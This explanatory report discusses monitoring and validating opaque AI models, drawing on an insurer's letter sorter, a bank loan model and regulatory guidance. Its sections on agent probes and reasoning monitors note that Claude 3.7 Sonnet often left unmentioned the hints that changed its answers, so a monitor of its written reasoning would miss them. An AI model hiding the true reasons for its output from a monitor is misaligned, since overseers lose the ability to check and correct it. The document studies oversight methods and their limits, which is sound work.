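In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays try probes on AI agents, which are systems that let a language model act by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. They read the activations just before each action and convert them into sparse autoencoder features. One probe then uses these features to predict whether the agent needs a tool at this step, and another predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk.

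The tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time for the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS and 71.4% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half of the steps needed a tool. When the researchers replayed recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. In the main test, however, the probe also raised false alarms at 23% of the GPT-OSS steps that didn't need a tool.

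The risk probe had higher accuracy, at 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but always answering "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7% because most tool calls were low-risk. The probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, which is a more useful measure than overall accuracy. The researchers assigned the risk levels using keyword lists, so these figures measure how well the probe reproduces those labels rather than how well it predicts real harm.

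The tool-need probe also worked on a second set of tasks without retraining. Its predictions matched the correct answers 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, more often than on the original test. The risk probe transferred less well, and Tatsat and Shater conclude that users would have to reset the alarm thresholds for a new set of tools.

Ordinary probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the original test. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the autoencoder because an auditor can see which features caused a warning. The advantage is clearest for the risk probe on Gemma, where the strongest features have labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". For tool need, an auditor would learn very little from a label like "punctuation, numbers, list sequences".

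The method does not seem to be in everyday use yet. Tatsat and Shater report results only on benchmark data, and Mannix calls it a "research setup" in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (2026).

### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor can also read the reasoning that some models write before answering. For example, if the insurer later used its model to draft replies, a second model could flag a draft whose reasoning mentioned that the customer was unlikely to complain.

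Such a monitor cannot detect a reason that the model did not write down. In Anthropic's experiments with hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention the hint in three-quarters of the cases where it changed the answer, so even a perfect monitor would have missed them. The sorting model writes only a label, so this kind of monitoring would not help with the daily post.

### When the developer changes the model

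Unlike the insurer, a company that uses a hosted model may not control when the model changes. Members of the AI Consortium, a British forum on AI in financial services, discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also identified a risk to the whole industry. For example, if several insurers used the same hosted model and an update made it worse at reading dialect, they would all start misfiling the same kind of letter at the same time.

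A drift test on the model's probabilities could detect such an update but could not distinguish it from a change in the incoming letters. To separate the two, a company can run the same set of letters through the model every week. Since these letters never change, any difference beyond the model's usual random variation must come from the model or the software around it.

The company should compare individual labels, as well as the overall score, before and after an update. If an update changes 20 labels in a fixed set of 500, correcting ten and making ten others wrong, the accuracy stays the same. At that rate, however, 40,000 letters a year would go to a different pile.

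Some developers let customers request a dated version of a model, which postpones the change until the developer retires that version. The customer can use the time to test the replacement on its own letters.

### Guidance from NIST

Official guidance on monitoring is scarce. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They describe best practices, tested methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Practitioners repeatedly asked them for more guidance, and basic questions remain open, including how often to monitor and how much of the work to automate.

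The report, published in March 2026, does offer a way to organise the work. It divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service is consistently available
- human factors, such as whether people can understand the system
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale effects on people

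The drift tests and audits in this section mostly concern functionality. An insurer that did only these could miss a problem in another category, such as clerks trusting the label "routine" so much that they no longer read those letters properly.

### Harm before the alarm

Suppose a storm brings 400 urgent letters a week about a new kind of roof damage, and the model marks 240 of them routine. The weekly sample of 200 would include two or three of these errors, on top of the usual eight. With an alarm set at 14 errors, the insurer would have about a one-in-six chance of noticing the problem each week. This would take six weeks on average, and by then the model would have misclassified about 1,400 of these letters. A clerk who read the errors instead of only counting them might notice the roof damage in the first week, but more than 200 customers would already be waiting.

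Some mistakes may never trigger an alarm. The letter about the flooded kitchen looks much like other letters, and the model may have classified it as routine with high confidence. There is no probe to detect letters about a plumber who failed to stop a leak. The insurer would find the mistake only if the customer complained or a clerk happened to pick the letter for the weekly audit.

Complaints are a poor guide to how many such mistakes there are, because some customers complain more readily than others. If people who write in dialect or have little English are less likely to complain, a bias against them would be especially hard to see in the complaint figures. A random audit avoids this problem because every letter has the same chance of selection. An audit of 200 letters a week, about 1% of the post, could estimate how many urgent letters the model misses, but it would leave about 99%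 of those letters in the routine pile.

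## Whether tested reliability can stand in for understanding

The insurer can test and monitor its model without knowing how it sorts letters. Many people think the resulting evidence is enough to justify using an opaque model, and they often compare these models to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors still had good reason to prescribe both, because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

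Applied to a model, the argument has four premises:

1. People may rely on a process that nobody can explain if they have good evidence that it gives the right result often enough.
2. Testing can provide this evidence for an opaque model.
3. The cases the model will handle in use are like the ones in the test.
4. The people affected by the model can reasonably demand only that it is right often enough.

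If all four premises are true, a company may use the model for the purpose it tested. The examples of aspirin and lithium support only the first premise. Whether the other three hold depends on the model and on what the company uses it for.

### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends trust in opaque medical AI with a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, doctors are justified in believing a system's result if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, they may believe that a recommended chemotherapy dose is right even if they can't follow how the system calculated it.

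The theory was first developed for computer simulations, and it lists four sources of evidence that a system is reliable. The insurer could collect all four.

| Source of evidence | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check the software on cases with known answers, and compare labels with what later happened to the customers |
| Robustness analysis | Reword letters, or retune with different random seeds, and see whether the labels change |
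| History of successes and failures | Keep the audit results for every version of the model |
| Expert knowledge | Have experienced clerks judge the labels |

The theory does not specify how reliable a system must be. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. The insurer would have to set its own limit, such as missing no more than 5% of urgent letters.

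Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. An explanation usually comes from a second program, such as one that draws a heatmap, and the user may understand that program no better than the model. But if tests can justify trust in an opaque model, they can also justify trust in an opaque explanation tool. Anthropic's researchers ran a test of this kind when they swapped the Texas features for California ones and the model answered "Sacramento".

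It is also unclear how far the theory can do without transparency. Durán and Jongsma first say that the theory does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that their commentators' most prominent worry was the theory's merits as an alternative to transparency.

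They do not claim that a trustworthy result settles what to do. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but they weigh the risks differently. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

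### Validation instead of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. For instance, a heatmap can highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing what about that area affected the diagnosis. They recommend thorough validation instead, including on data from outside the place where the model was developed, and advise against requiring explanations before a model can be used.

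*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help users understand a system and improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends explanations against these criticisms.

The accuracy of a model and its users together can matter more than the accuracy of the model alone. Suppose an opaque model gets 8 of every 100 cases wrong and its users catch 1, leaving 7 errors, while a readable model gets 10 wrong but its users can see the reasoning and catch 4, leaving 6. The less accurate model then gives better results. But a convincing wrong explanation could also persuade users to accept errors they would otherwise have caught. Only a test that includes the users can show which effect is larger.

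The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems. She mainly objects to showing doctors an explanation as a reason to accept a particular result.

### When the model or its inputs change

A company may retune its model every few months, while a lithium tablet contains the same substance as it did 30 years ago. The comparison with medicines can still hold, because the company can keep a model's weights fixed for as long as it likes and test each retuned version as a new product. If the insurer tested four versions a year on 2,000 fresh letters each, it would need 8,000 labelled letters, or about three days' post.

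Changes in the inputs are harder to deal with. Medicines have a similar problem, because the patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. But even when doctors don't know how a drug works, they usually know something about how age, weight or kidney disease affects patients' responses to it. The insurer has no comparable knowledge of how its model responds to different kinds of letters. A new phone app could also change the letters overnight, whereas human bodies change slowly. The comparison therefore supports using a model only if the company keeps testing it, probably more often than anyone retests an established drug.

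### Where a test result stops applying

Engineers understand how a bridge carries weight, so they can calculate whether it will hold a load that nobody has tried. The insurer cannot calculate how well its model will handle letters about a new kind of storm damage. It knows the model is 96% accurate on letters like the old ones, but not how different a letter has to be before that figure no longer applies.

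Defenders of testing reply that explanations have often misled people about such limits. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive operation for breast cancer, because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect that beta-carotene supplements would help prevent lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because people taking them developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate.

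These cases show that a plausible theory is no substitute for testing, but bridges suggest that a correct account of the mechanism could still be useful. Nobody can currently give the insurer such an account of its model. The insurer can, however, use the model only on the kinds of letters it has tested and send the rest to clerks. To do this, it has to recognise unfamiliar letters, which drift tests do imperfectly.

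A test can also measure something other than what matters. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they got extra treatment. A model that had learned this pattern could do well on held-out records, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would put asthma patients in danger.

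Testing the model on the decision the hospital plans to make is a fair response, because the prediction was accurate and only this use of it would be wrong. But someone first has to notice that the decision and the prediction are different questions. In this case, researchers noticed because a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers risk.

### Reasons and repairs

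A person may also be owed a reason for a decision, however accurate the model is on average. Defenders of opaque models point out that people often can't explain their own decisions reliably either, and may make up a reason afterwards. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding how the scanners work.

A lender can take responsibility for a decision without giving a reason for it. An applicant who is refused a loan may need one to correct a mistake in the file, challenge an unfair criterion or find out what to change before applying again. The lender can partly meet these needs without knowing how the model works, by changing a detail in the application and running it again. If lowering the applicant's debt from €9,000 to €4,000 changes the recommendation from "refuse" to "approve", the debt made a difference. But other changes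 might have had the same effect, and the lender chooses which one to mention. The result also does not show whether the model treats debt fairly.

Errors are harder to repair when nobody can diagnose them. In an ordinary program, an engineer can find the faulty line and rewrite it. The insurer can't do that with its model, but it could rewrite the flooded-kitchen letter in several ways and see which versions the model labels urgent. If removing the plumber's visit changes the label, staff could collect a few hundred letters about failed repairs, correct their labels and tune the model again. Knowing which detail in the letter affects the label may be enough to fix the problem, but the engineers can't be sure that the new tuning changed only what they intended, so they have to repeat the full test.

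### The letter sorter and a loan model

The argument from reliability is fairly strong for the letter sorter. Staff can open any letter in either pile, so the insurer can measure both kinds of error. Customers mainly want their letters read soon and have little interest in how they were sorted. Staff can also move a misfiled letter as soon as they find it, although they can't undo the time a family has spent without heating. If clerks read the routine pile within three days instead of three weeks, a mistake would do much less harm. With regular audits and a shorter wait, tested reliability seems enough to justify using the sorter.

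Suppose a bank tunes the same base model on old applications to recommend whether to approve or refuse a loan. The bank can see which approved customers fail to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly refuses many reliable applicants from one district, they never get a loan and so never appear in the repayment records. Even if the bank tested the model properly, it could still have no direct measure of this error.

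It could get one by approving a random sample of the applicants that the model wants to refuse. Suppose the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €9,000 on one that the customer doesn't. If it approves 100 of these applicants and 30 default, it loses

30 × €9,000 − 70 × €1,000 = €200,000.

In return it learns that the default rate among such applicants is probably between about 21% and 40%.

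Accurate predictions would still not settle whom to refuse. If p is the probability of default, the bank expects to make money only when

1,000(1 − p) > 9,000p,

which means that p is below 10%. An applicant with a 15% risk would therefore get a refusal, despite having an 85% chance of repaying. The cut-off reflects the bank's costs and not what the refusal costs the applicant, who may lose a home. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and no test of the model can do it for them.

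The loan model therefore needs more than evidence of reliability. The bank should be able to give reasons for individual refusals and let applicants challenge them. Loan data often come in tables, so Rudin's argument for simple models also applies more strongly to the loan model than to the letters.

### What the rules accept

Regulators in Europe and the United States mostly want evidence of performance, and they differ in how much explanation they want as well.

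| Rules | Explanation | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required for outputs and some decisions | Required |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | One of several options | Recommended |
| US framework for banks' generative AI | One factor in assessing risk | Testing and monitoring are among its topics |
| FDA change control plans | Not required for how the model works | Required |

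The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The loan model would normally be high-risk if it assessed individual people. The letter sorter probably would not be high-risk, because the list does not include sorting letters about home insurance.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions that come with a system must state how accurate it is and describe known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and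 analysing performance data after the system goes on the market.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act therefore requires both explanation and evidence, but it does not require an explanation of how the weights produce an output. A bank might satisfy Article 86 by telling an applicant that the model recommended refusal, that an officer reviewed the recommendation, and that existing debt was the main factor, though it would still need good evidence that debt was the main factor.

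Parliament and the member states have postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter, but they cover high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are among those postponed. According to Legal 500, a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that deploys its loan model in 2027 would have to judge whether a later retuning counts as such a change.

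A system may remain in the high-risk category even if a person signs off on its decisions. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance on hiring focuses on how much the system actually influences the decision, even when a person formally makes it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a loan officer who accepts nearly every refusal the model recommends.

### US bank guidance

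From 2011, US banks followed supervisory guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following it.

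Under the guidance, a bank should validate a model by assessing whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. Assessing the design may involve examining the underlying theory, but for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models "may be more practical". A bank can therefore use an explanation as part of its evidence, but the guidance does not require one. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

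The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It covers other kinds of AI but does not define "generative", so it is not obvious how a bank should classify a language model tuned to output only "approve" or "refuse". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

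In November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". OCC (2026) recommends judging a system more by the possible consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse a decision and whether it can explain or trace the output, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026). The framework imposes no new requirements.

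A bank with excellent test results could follow the guidance on model risk and still break other laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons if they ask for them.

### Medical devices that change

A US manufacturer normally needs new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. This would be a heavy burden for manufacturers that want to retrain their AI software regularly. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes in advance.

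Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner and specify which test images it will use and what score the new version must reach. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the manufacturer wants to use the software for a different disease, the plan does not cover the change.

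These plans are a practical answer to the objection that a retuned model is no longer the one that passed the test. The insurer could write a similar plan before each retuning. It might release a new version only if that version misses at most 5% of 1,800 fresh urgent letters and does no worse on letters in dialect. Setting the limits beforehand would stop the engineers from choosing them to suit the result.

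### What practitioners do

Practitioners seem to use explanations mostly to find faults in models, and much less to inform the people those models affect. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at a range of organisations and found that the main users of explanation tools were engineers debugging their own models.

They may also trust these tools too much. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. Many overestimated what the tools could show, and few could accurately describe what their charts meant. Both studies are older than current language models, but newer tools such as sparse autoencoders are no easier to read.

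Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve describes keeping an inventory of models as common in the industry. Banking practice is less settled for generative AI. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots.

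A few interview studies cited by Durán and Jongsma suggest that patients accept medical AI because it is reliable and improves diagnosis, and because trained doctors remain involved. The last reason depends on whether the doctors can catch the system's mistakes. The insurer could test whether its own clerks catch mistakes by slipping 50 deliberately mislabeled letters into their work and counting how many they correct.
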